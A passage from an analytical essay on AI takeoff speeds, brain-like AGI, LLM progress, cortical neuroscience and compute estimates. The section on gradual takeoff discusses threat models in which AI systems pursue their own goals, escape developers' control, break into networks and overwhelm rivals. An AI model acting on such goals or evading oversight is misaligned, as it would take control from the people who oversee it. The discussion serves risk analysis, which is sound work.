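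### Whether weaker versions would be useful

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training LLMs on human ratings, gave the best-known version of the gradualist view in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today, so the change would be obvious. He reasoned that before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, somebody usually builds one that does it slightly less well, and people use that one if it is profitable.

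Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a worse version of a technology often exists but isn't useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower.

One of Byrnes's commenters argued that the brain can't be an all-or-nothing invention. Evolution generally keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's algorithm must have built up from parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there were 20 such parts, researchers might find a few and get an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled worker, then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a system missing important parts would do nothing LLMs couldn't already do, so it wouldn't impress anyone. Another commenter added that steam engines improved step by step from cruder engines that worked, but somebody copying a modern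 one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

Developers could also combine an incomplete brain-like system with an LLM. Greenblatt thought this likely, since almost every approach to AI allows some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, and the LLM's knowledge would make the hybrid useful sooner. Byrnes asked him to imagine Alice with an added module that made her repeat whatever Bob had said in the same situation. Byrnes thought the module would interfere with her understanding. Greenblatt answered that LLMs do more than repeat things, since training them on miscellaneous computer code, for example, makes them better at many other tasks. Byrnes's example is a good argument against adding a crude reflex, but it doesn't rule out a brain-like learner benefiting from an LLM in some other way.

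Much of this disagreement comes from the point at which Byrnes starts measuring. He counts a brain-like system as impressive only when it does something LLMs can't, so as LLMs improve, a system must be closer to superintelligence before it counts. This makes his two-year figure easier to believe, but it also means the system would arrive in a world with more powerful AI than we have now. If LLMs were doing most scientific work by then, a sudden arrival would be less of a shock than the one he describes, in which superintelligence appears in a world much like today's.

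### Where progress in LLMs has come from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes looked for evidence about long series of small improvements. He describes two schools of thought. One is that once people are trying to do a particular thing in machine learning, they soon get close to the most efficient method their data and hardware allow. The other is that there are many improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient. Takeoff would be slower if brain-like AGI needed improvements of that kind.

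Two estimates of progress in LLMs seem to support the second school, but Byrnes thinks both are misleading. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, which would compound to roughly 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes credits a large gain to the Transformer, the network design that LLMs have used since about 2018, but he estimates that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm amount to perhaps a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.

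Byrnes attributes much of Epoch's figure to how Epoch accounts for scale. Suppose the Transformer is *N* times as efficient as the older design in a small model and 10*N* times as efficient in a large one. If developers switched to it in 2018 and then only built bigger models, Epoch's method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had improved them. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work together badly and then fixes the problem, it may count the fix as better algorithms and the chips as more computing power.

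As a check, he used nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a reduction of roughly 600 times. Byrnes suggests it might divide as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
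| Better training data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, and the learning algorithm contributes only a factor of 5. Brain-like AGI wouldn't depend on training data as LLMs do, and Byrnes thinks it would need so little computing that researchers could test ideas much faster. He therefore reads the history of LLMs as some support for a sudden takeoff. Oddly, he associates the school of thought he is defending with Christiano, the leading gradualist.

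Byrnes offers all this tentatively, saying that he has no experience training LLMs, that his breakdown for nanochat is a rough guess, and that such analogies aren't strong evidence either way. Another problem with the comparison is that efficiency gains reduce the resources developers need to reach an existing standard, whereas a takeoff depends on how fast they reach new ones. Byrnes puts training on human ratings, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, long written reasoning and tool use in a separate category because they aren't really efficiency gains. Yet these are among the changes that turned text predictors into agents. They arrived over several years and each was useful immediately, as gradualists would expect.

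### A new method that starts where LLMs stop

Byrnes tentatively forecasts that a new kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. To people who think five years is too soon, he points out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centres and train a large workforce during that time. A new method wouldn't have to wait for these because they already exist. He answers people who think 25 years is too long by saying that simple ideas can take decades to find.

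One of his readers found this reassuring. If LLMs were going to stall, the reader saw no strong reason to expect something better within ten years, given that neuroscientists have been studying the brain for so long without finding its central algorithm. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against taking that comfort in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another *x* years is

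*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

The Transformer was nine years old, so on this rule the chance of waiting more than nine years for an equally big advance is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so the chance that the advance comes within three years is 25%. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule doesn't account for how hard the next discovery is. It is a reasonable answer to someone who is sure that a new method must be decades away, but a poor basis for predicting any particular date.

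Alexander also expects the change from LLMs to a new approach to be smooth. He thinks the leading laboratories will have little reason to risk money on anything else as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing proposals, then give the best one all the computing power they have built up for LLMs. Progress would continue from where LLMs stalled, at about the same rate.

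Byrnes would accept part of this, because he too thinks a new method will get little attention until it does something LLMs can't, but he disagrees about the rate. In early 2026 he also explained why the laboratories might overlook the right proposal, comparing LLMs to aeroplanes and brain-like AGI to a rocket. A heat-resistant tile for spacecraft doesn't improve aeroplanes, so people who care only about aeroplanes may dismiss it. Similarly, useful pieces of a brain-like algorithm could sit in published papers for years because they don't improve LLMs.

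### Whether LLMs get there first

LLMs might reach superintelligence without the new method. Byrnes disagreed in 2025, writing that they never would, whatever reinforcement learning or extra software developers added, though he said he could be wrong and encouraged others to plan for that case. He also rejected the idea that LLMs would discover the new method themselves, and expected them to help researchers only as search engines and programming libraries do.

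In February 2026 he said that LLMs could do more than he would have guessed earlier. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", because a chess engine can keep improving at chess without becoming good at anything else. He now thought, more narrowly, that LLMs might invent one new mathematical concept but couldn't absorb it, work with it for months and then build further concepts on it. They keep new ideas in their working text, which has limited room, while most of their knowledge is in connections that stay fixed after training. In July 2026 he added a link to his analysis of LLM progress to the original essay, but left its prediction about LLMs unchanged.

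In his 2025 essay, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, to explain how a simple algorithm for intelligence could remain undiscovered despite the money spent on AI. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, even though there was a million-dollar prize for doing so. He wrote that companies might not have succeeded even if they had spent billions of dollars on it, and that the difficulty didn't mean the proof had to be long.

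The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's models. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. So billions of dollars of investment did lead to a proof, although the companies had spent the money on AI, not on the hypothesis, and the proof is not short. Byrnes had said only that things *might* turn out otherwise, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes the hypothesis a poor example of a problem that can remain unsolved despite heavy investment.

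The proof is also relevant to whether LLMs can do original research. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He adds that nobody has yet drawn general lessons about doing mathematics from it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes several other results from the same ten days of November and also says people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

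A proof of that size still poses a difficulty for Byrnes's narrower claim, because it builds a long series of results on earlier ones. He could answer that Lean, a proof checker, did some of what he thinks LLMs can't do. A model can store each result outside itself and use Lean to check it, so the model doesn't need to learn the result permanently or judge whether it is sound. Human mathematicians developed their subject for millennia without such a checker, and most sciences still have nothing like it.

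The length of the tasks that models can finish is further evidence. By February 2026, results from the evaluation group METR suggested that models could do work that takes a person several hours, perhaps up to fourteen, although the tests were becoming too easy to give a firm figure. Search engines and programming libraries don't complete such tasks on their own, so Byrnes's comparison no longer fits well. That same month, he said LLMs were much better at imitating what people do in minutes or hours than what they do over weeks or months. He also warned against generalising from coding, because AI companies have worked especially hard on it and spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data.

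However, succeeding at tasks that take a few hours is not enough to make a discovery. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row, and an agent had an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80%, it would complete them about once in ten attempts. Real agents can try again after a failure, but only if they or the people supervising them notice it. Byrnes expects LLMs working alone to be bad at noticing their failures, as in his example of the sealed simulated world, where their errors accumulate.

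The evidence suggests that LLMs in late 2026 were more than tools but not yet independent researchers. The trend weighs against Byrnes's view, since the Riemann proof came only nine months after he admitted that LLMs could already do more than he would have guessed. A human researcher with thousands of such agents could test many more ideas about new learning algorithms than one without them. LLMs could therefore greatly speed up the search for brain-like AGI even if none ever thought of it unprompted.

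One can also agree with Byrnes about what LLMs lack and still expect superintelligence soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many forecasters revising their dates that month after a new report from METR, though he notes that there are also many sceptics.

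### Why a gradual takeoff could still end badly

Although Christiano holds the gradualist view, he said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, as humans are now, and that nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Byrnes's 90%.

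In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them much. These are one expert's judgements, not derived from a model. But he had recently joined OpenAI's board, and his dates are much earlier than Byrnes's, though Byrnes expects the more sudden takeoff.

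The two positions are compatible because "gradual" describes the size of the steps, not how long they take. A series of AI systems, each somewhat better than the last and each in wide use, could reach superintelligence in two or three years if AI did more and more of the research. A gradual takeoff also means powerful AI arrives earlier. Byrnes expects the world to stay fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence, whereas Christiano expects the upheaval to start well before it.

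People might not use the intermediate steps to protect themselves. Christiano told Patel that at some point in a rapid series of improvements, developers would quite likely lose the ability to control what they were building. Slowing down then would be risky, because the laboratories' security is too weak to prevent the theft of a powerful system or the techniques behind it. If a laboratory paused, a competitor might steal its model and continue developing it. Christiano therefore thinks the laboratories should stop improving their algorithms "right now" until they can protect them (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

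Gradualists, including Christiano, also hope that friendly AI will use up the opportunities a hostile one would need, for instance by repairing insecure computers or bidding up the price of spare chips. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough, because a smarter AI may find opportunities that earlier systems missed. A superintelligence might easily break into a network that is secure against a moderately intelligent AI. Even if progress came in five steps instead of one, he expects at least one step to be big enough for the newest system to overwhelm everything before it. His argument is weaker if the steps are small and many developers take them at about the same time, since each new system would then face rivals almost as capable as itself. But those rivals would protect people only if they cared about people or remained under human control.

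If LLMs reach superintelligence first, nobody may need to copy the brain deliberately. Byrnes's concern about motives would still apply, because he expects any LLM that went far beyond human knowledge to become ruthless too.

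## Whether the brain's learning method can be copied, and how much computing it needs

Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff assumes that somebody will find the brain's learning method and that it will run on cheap hardware. The extinction argument assumes only that engineers can reproduce the method in software and that the resulting system would go on to surpass people. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from neuroscience and estimates of how much computing a brain does.

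### A uniform cortex that starts from scratch

The brain's learning method would be easier to copy if it were simple. Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that the cortex uses roughly one learning algorithm everywhere, and he also thinks the cortex starts learning from scratch. Either claim could be true without the other, since a cortex could run one algorithm throughout and still begin life with useful settings, or it could start from scratch and use a different algorithm in each region.

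Learning from scratch is also a narrower idea than plasticity, the brain's ability to change. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares plasticity to having variables in a computer program. A video game uses a variable to track a player's health, but updating that variable isn't learning. Similarly, experience changes the cortex, but this doesn't show that the cortex began without knowledge. Byrnes thinks Hawkins and the neuroscientists Randall O'Reilly and Dileep George would probably accept most of his view. Opponents of the view include evolutionary psychologists and people who say evolution "pretrained" the cortex.

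Anatomy gives some support to the idea that the cortex is uniform. The cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick and usually has six layers, and similar types of cell connect in similar ways in the regions for vision, touch and language. In the late 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of one basic unit, the cortical column, repeated many times. Hawkins adds that the human cortex expanded greatly within a few million years, which was enough time for evolution to produce more copies of a circuit but probably not many new circuits. People can also program computers, and no special circuit can have evolved for that.

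The repeated circuit may still be complicated, since even a hundred neurons could do something very hard to understand. Byrnes argues more convincingly that a single algorithm able to learn to recognise a scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine would have to rely on general principles. One such principle might be that things are made of other things, and another that what has happened once may happen again.

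The size of the genome limits how much knowledge could be innate. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each can take four values, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

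That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it described only the brain, so the genome can't specify each connection separately. But its 750 megabytes could still hold many compact rules that produce useful wiring.

### Rerouted senses

The best-known experiments on uniformity come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT, where researchers operated on newborn ferrets. They destroyed some of the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the auditory thalamus from the ear. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. In 2000 Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that many cells in this cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle. The cells were arranged by preferred angle in pinwheel patterns, as in normal visual cortex.

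Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets saw or heard light. They rewired only one hemisphere, then trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light, which they showed only to the normal hemisphere. When they later showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights, so they apparently saw the light rather than heard it.

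These results are strong evidence that the input to a sensory area does much to determine what it learns, but weaker evidence that the whole cortex uses a single algorithm. The pinwheels in the rewired cortex were less orderly than normal ones, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. Vision and hearing may also need similar processing at this early stage, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about regions involved in planning or language.

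Studies of blind people provide evidence in humans. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from an early age and found activity in their primary visual cortex while they read Braille. A scan can't show whether such activity is useful, so Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses. The blind readers made more mistakes, whereas pulses over the same area didn't impair touch in sighted people. Later, a woman blind from birth lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although she could still feel the dots.

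Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disputed the usual interpretation of such findings in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a review of ten classic studies that included work on blind people and rewired ferrets. They argued that the cortex strengthens abilities it already has rather than taking on entirely new ones. For instance, visual cortex might receive some information from touch in everyone and rely on it more when the eyes send nothing. That would still require learning, but an area's original wiring would limit what it could become.

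Work on monkeys suggests how learning and innate wiring might combine. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised macaques without letting them see faces, partly by having their human carers wear welding masks. The monkeys didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces, and they looked more at hands than at faces. But their cortex had a normal overall map of the visual field, and the same laboratory found much of that map in newborns. The map seems to be innate, or nearly so, while the category "face" depends on experience.

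### Evidence for innate structure

The evolutionary psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind includes many mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. Cosmides's best-known experiments use a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test an "if–then" rule. Most people choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule of the same form is about someone taking a benefit without meeting the conditions. Cosmides and Tooby explain the difference by proposing a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

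Such results show that adults are better at some problems than at others with the same logical form, but a lifetime of dealing with people could produce that difference. Learning to read similarly leaves adults with a patch of cortex that specialises in written words, in about the same place in each person. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so the patch can't have evolved for reading. Its location probably reflects which other regions it connects to.

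Both sides also cite deaf children in Nicaragua, who developed a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s. Pinker sees this as evidence of an instinct for language. Byrnes uses it to show that human learning can produce grammar without a grammatical language to imitate. One of his readers pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents started from random settings and learned to cooperate for reward. The agents invented symbols with consistent meanings and combined them. A general learner with suitable rewards can therefore produce a rudimentary code, though the agents' code was far simpler than Nicaraguan Sign Language.

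Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, draws a different conclusion from the small genome. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), which contains the wiring calculation above, he argues that most of an animal's abilities appear too early, and after too little experience, for learning to explain them. A colt can stand within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught. Zador thinks evolution has produced compact wiring rules that give each animal most of its behaviour from the start and let it learn the rest quickly. The genome's small size may even help, because it leaves no room for details that matter only in one situation.

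Byrnes can accept most of Zador's examples, because he puts innate behaviour in the steering subsystem. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy can still walk, eat and groom themselves. Newborn babies turn further to follow a simple drawing of a face than a scrambled one. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that older structures beneath the cortex guide this response, keeping faces in view while the cortex learns about them. O'Reilly cites their work to support the idea that the cortex starts from scratch.

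Some evidence of inborn ability is harder to attribute to parts of the brain outside the learning subsystem. In 2010 two teams recorded from young rats on their first trips out of the nest. Cells that track the direction of the head already worked much as they do in adults, and cells that respond to particular places were present in a cruder form. Both kinds of cell are in or near the hippocampus, which Byrnes thinks learns from scratch. He could answer that evolution supplied a layout in which these responses emerge quickly, but that would bring his view closer to Zador's.

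It can also be hard to separate what is innate from what is learned. Before a mouse's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retinas in a pattern resembling what the mouse will later see as it moves forward. The genome seems to provide practice material for the brain to learn from, rather than finished knowledge. Programmers could do something similar with simulated data.

Cortical areas differ from one another too, and one study distinguished 180 in each hemisphere. The main layer for receiving input is thick in visual cortex and nearly absent in motor cortex, and primates' visual cortex is much more densely packed with neurons than most other regions. Byrnes allows for differences in layout and in settings such as learning speed. If each of 180 areas had ten important settings, engineers would have to find 1,800 numbers, which is very little information. But testing one set of numbers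 might mean training a whole system for weeks.

The evidence strongly suggests that experience supplies most of the detailed content of the human cortex. It doesn't show that the cortex starts with nothing useful, and it is still unclear whether one algorithm explains all of it. The premise that engineers can reproduce the method doesn't require either claim to be exactly right. Innate structure would give engineers more to copy, or the system more to learn, and would make Byrnes's short forecasts less likely.

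### Whether deep learning already does what the cortex does

Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, may already capture the cortex's main principle. A commenter who had modelled another part of the brain told Byrnes that the cortex seems to build an enormous predictive model, roughly as LLMs do. On this view, AI mostly lacks equivalents of the regions beneath the cortex, so an AGI might be an LLM with those parts added.

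Comparisons with brain recordings give this some support. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects also predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to pictures. Later studies found that language models predict some human brain activity during reading, though part of the match comes from simple features such as a word's position in a sentence. A network and a brain can also form similar representations by different methods, because both adapt to the same world.

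Another of Byrnes's readers noted that several alternatives to the Transformer perform about as well as it does. He took this to mean that the methods share a limit and that most further gains come from scale. A third reader answered that the shared limit could be a flaw in the whole approach.

The strongest reason to think something is missing is that people and LLMs learn so differently. LLMs train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears, and they don't learn anything lasting from ordinary use. Standard training also sends detailed error signals backwards through the entire network, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything equivalent. If the brain's method turns out to be close to deep learning, it becomes more plausible that engineers can copy it, but Byrnes's sharp contrast between LLMs and brain-like AGI becomes less plausible.

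### What brain-inspired research had shown by late 2026

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that there were dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortical layers do, and that simulations based on them were unimpressive toys with no practical use. Some researchers question the idea behind such simulations. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated whether brains compute at all in *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (The Transmitter, December 2026). An engineer doesn't need to settle that question if a program can do the same useful work. But if thinking depends on physical processes that the usual models leave out, a program would have to include them, which might take a lot more computing.

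Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project has built the most direct test of the column theory, a program called Monty. Monty learns about an object by moving a small sensor over it, much as a person might explore a mug with one fingertip. At each point it stores what it sensed and where on the object that was. To recognise an object later, it keeps thousands of guesses about what the object is and how it is turned. It uses each guess to predict what the sensor will find after the next movement, and drops the guesses that fail. Monty can also use several learning modules, which examine different points and vote on the answer.

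*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes Monty's first quantitative test, which used a standard set of household objects. Leadholm and colleagues report that Monty recognised objects in new positions after little training and could learn new ones without overwriting what it knew. These results address a problem that many neural networks handle badly, but they are a long way from general intelligence. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation", and the test covered neither language nor long-term planning. Leadholm and colleagues also left reinforcement learning for future research, so Monty has a small version of Hawkins's map without the rewards that Byrnes considers essential.

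LeCun's programme has far more money. He left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He wants AI to learn a model of the physical world by predicting abstract descriptions of what will happen rather than every pixel. In Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he explains why he thinks LLMs are a dead end. The funding shows that investors take him seriously, but not that the method will produce AGI. In September 2026 an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

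LeCun and Randall Balestriero announced in October that a small model trained on suitable data had formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). If the result holds widely, it supports Byrnes's expectation that a better method would need much less computing. But a good picture of the world is only one part of the design. Tech Times also describes preprints from LeCun's circle in May that found current models still brittle.

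LeCun also worked with Ying Wang and others at New York University on a world model that adapts while it plans. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) gives the example of a robot that finds an object lighter than it expected. Such adjustments are useful, but they are much less than mastering a new profession over several years.

Mainstream AI research borrows most openly from the brain in its work on continual learning. When a network learns something new, the changes to its connections can destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this partly because the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, describes Nested Learning, a Google method that likewise gives a network fast-changing and slow-changing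 parts. A test model called HOPE did better than standard Transformer models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion adjustable connections, while a leading commercial model has an estimated trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), adds a version of sleep, in which the model periodically stops taking in new material. It unlocks fresh connections in its slower parts and trains them to reproduce what the faster parts have learned. Then it "dreams" by generating its own practice material and training on it with reinforcement learning. The researchers report that sleep helped the model absorb new facts and do better on several tests of learning over time. The design combines continual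 learning with reinforcement learning, as brains do, but it starts with a language model rather than learning from scratch.

An Anthropic researcher had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In late October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described LLMs as "largely static" once deployed. By then, brain-inspired research had produced working versions of several abilities that people have and LLMs lack, each in a limited setting. No project had combined them into a system that could learn an unfamiliar job and do it for months.

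### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of the computing needed usually start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. One of his methods multiplies the number of signals passing between neurons each second (10¹³ to 10¹⁵) by the number of arithmetic operations for each signal (1 to 100), which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

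In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues for an estimate at the low end. He thinks the brain has closer to 10¹⁴ connections than 10¹⁵ and that each carries a signal only about once every ten seconds, and he counts one operation per signal. He expects that engineers could reduce the total further, perhaps a hundredfold, by running the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its neurons. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ operations per second a very conservative upper limit.

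He illustrates the saving with programs that let a PC run games for the Super Nintendo, a console from 1990. A nearly perfect imitation of the console's circuits strained a PC whose clock was 1,000 times faster than the console's. In the 1990s, rougher programs had run the same games on PCs only about eight times faster than the console. But the programmers knew what the console was supposed to do. Researchers who don't yet know which features of neurons matter might have to simulate many unimportant ones.

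A gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card can do about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one would be enough to run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent about three years improving the algorithm. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit, and he suspects that some forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms.

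One reader objected that graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers (*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*). Few connections in a brain are active at any moment, and a chip can waste most of its capacity on such sparse calculations. If chips ran at 1% of their normal speed, Byrnes's algorithm would need 100 times as many. Engineers might find a denser version of the algorithm or build a more suitable chip, but his estimate doesn't show that they would.

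### What it would take to train one

If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 6 × 10²³ in its first twenty years (about 6 × 10⁸ seconds). That is about 3% of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could learn from scratch with even less, about 2 × 10²² operations, or a thousandth of what GPT-4 needed.

Suppose a laboratory has ten data-centre chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁵, so Byrnes's figure would take

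(2 × 10²²) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

A reader who discussed the question with Byrnes used 3 × 10²³ operations as a rough figure for a human lifetime of computing, and put its cost at about $200,000 in 2025. The same ten chips would need 2.4 years to do that many operations.

| Total operations | Basis | Time on ten chips | Chips needed to finish in 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|
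| 2 × 10²² | Byrnes's guess | 58 days | 10 |
| 3 × 10²³ | The reader's lifetime figure | 2.4 years | 150 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 20 years at 10¹⁵ a second | 4.8 years | 300 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4's training | 158 years | 10,000 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 20 years at 10¹⁷ a second | 475 years | 30,000 |

A university could afford the first row and a well-funded start-up the next two, which affects how easily governments could monitor such work. Large AI companies could afford any of them. Some of Byrnes's other statements imply more hardware than the first row suggests. He expects training to take a couple of weeks, which would require about 40 of these chips even at 2 × 10²² operations. One gaming card at the speed he quotes would take more than seven years.

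All these figures are for one successful run of a system that learns as efficiently as a child. Researchers would go through many failed runs first. If the first working system were 1,000 times less efficient, as Greenblatt suggested, the reader's figure would rise to 3 × 10²⁶. That is 15 times GPT-4's total, though some companies had already trained models on that scale by 2025.

If evolution did part of the brain's learning, which is disputed, then the computing a brain does in 20 years of experience is only part of what produced its abilities. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the neural computing during animal evolution came to about 10⁴¹ operations, which no company could repeat. Engineers wouldn't need to repeat it if they could read the useful structure from living brains or work it out by reasoning. But if they had to search blindly for even a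 small part of that structure, the search could take much more computing than the training.

### The memory objection

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections needs one byte, a copy would take up 100 terabytes. A laboratory would need 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to store it, however few operations it performed. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued on similar grounds that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips rather than one.

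Byrnes replies that the brain stores much less information than its number of connections suggests. He first estimated that an adult brain holds no more than about 10 gigabytes, partly by comparing its knowledge of language and facts with an LLM's. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would accumulate that much in 25 years. Many connections may hold duplicate information. For example, each patch of visual cortex seems to learn separately how to detect edges, whereas a program can learn this once and use it everywhere.

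In 2024 he raised the upper limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. He kept his main forecast, but the correction makes it harder to defend. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for his first estimate but not for the revised upper limit. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Even if 100 gigabytes fitted, it could go through them only ten times a second.

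A system might not have to read all its stored knowledge at once. Byrnes imagines Bob, who looks at a painting and doesn't think of a similar drawing by Alice until she mentions it. If Bob's brain had checked every memory against the painting, he would have noticed the resemblance himself. Most of what people know therefore seems to go unused at any moment, and a computer could keep that knowledge in slower, cheaper storage.

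Cannell also suspected that compressing memory would increase the arithmetic required, because the system would have to decompress what it needed. Byrnes doubts this because GPT-3 stored its knowledge compactly and, by his rough calculation, used about a tenth of the brain's computing for a comparable thought. But he lists memory among the most likely reasons his estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Networks also often learn better when they are much larger than their finished knowledge requires, and engineers compress them afterwards. So a trained AGI might fit on a gaming computer even if training it took a data centre.

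### Speed, copies, size and shared learning

A system that only matched one person would pose little danger to everyone else. The premise that it would later surpass people depends on the advantages software has over brains.

Copying is the best established. A trained network is a file, and an exact copy behaves the same way in the same circumstances. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of their LLMs, and the hardware that trained a brain-like AGI could also run many copies of it. If a set of chips gets through 20 years of experience in 58 days, it is running at about 126 times human speed. It could afterwards run about 126 copies at human speed, assuming that working takes as much computing per second of experience as learning did. This number doesn't depend on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. The copies would save time only on work they could divide between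 them.

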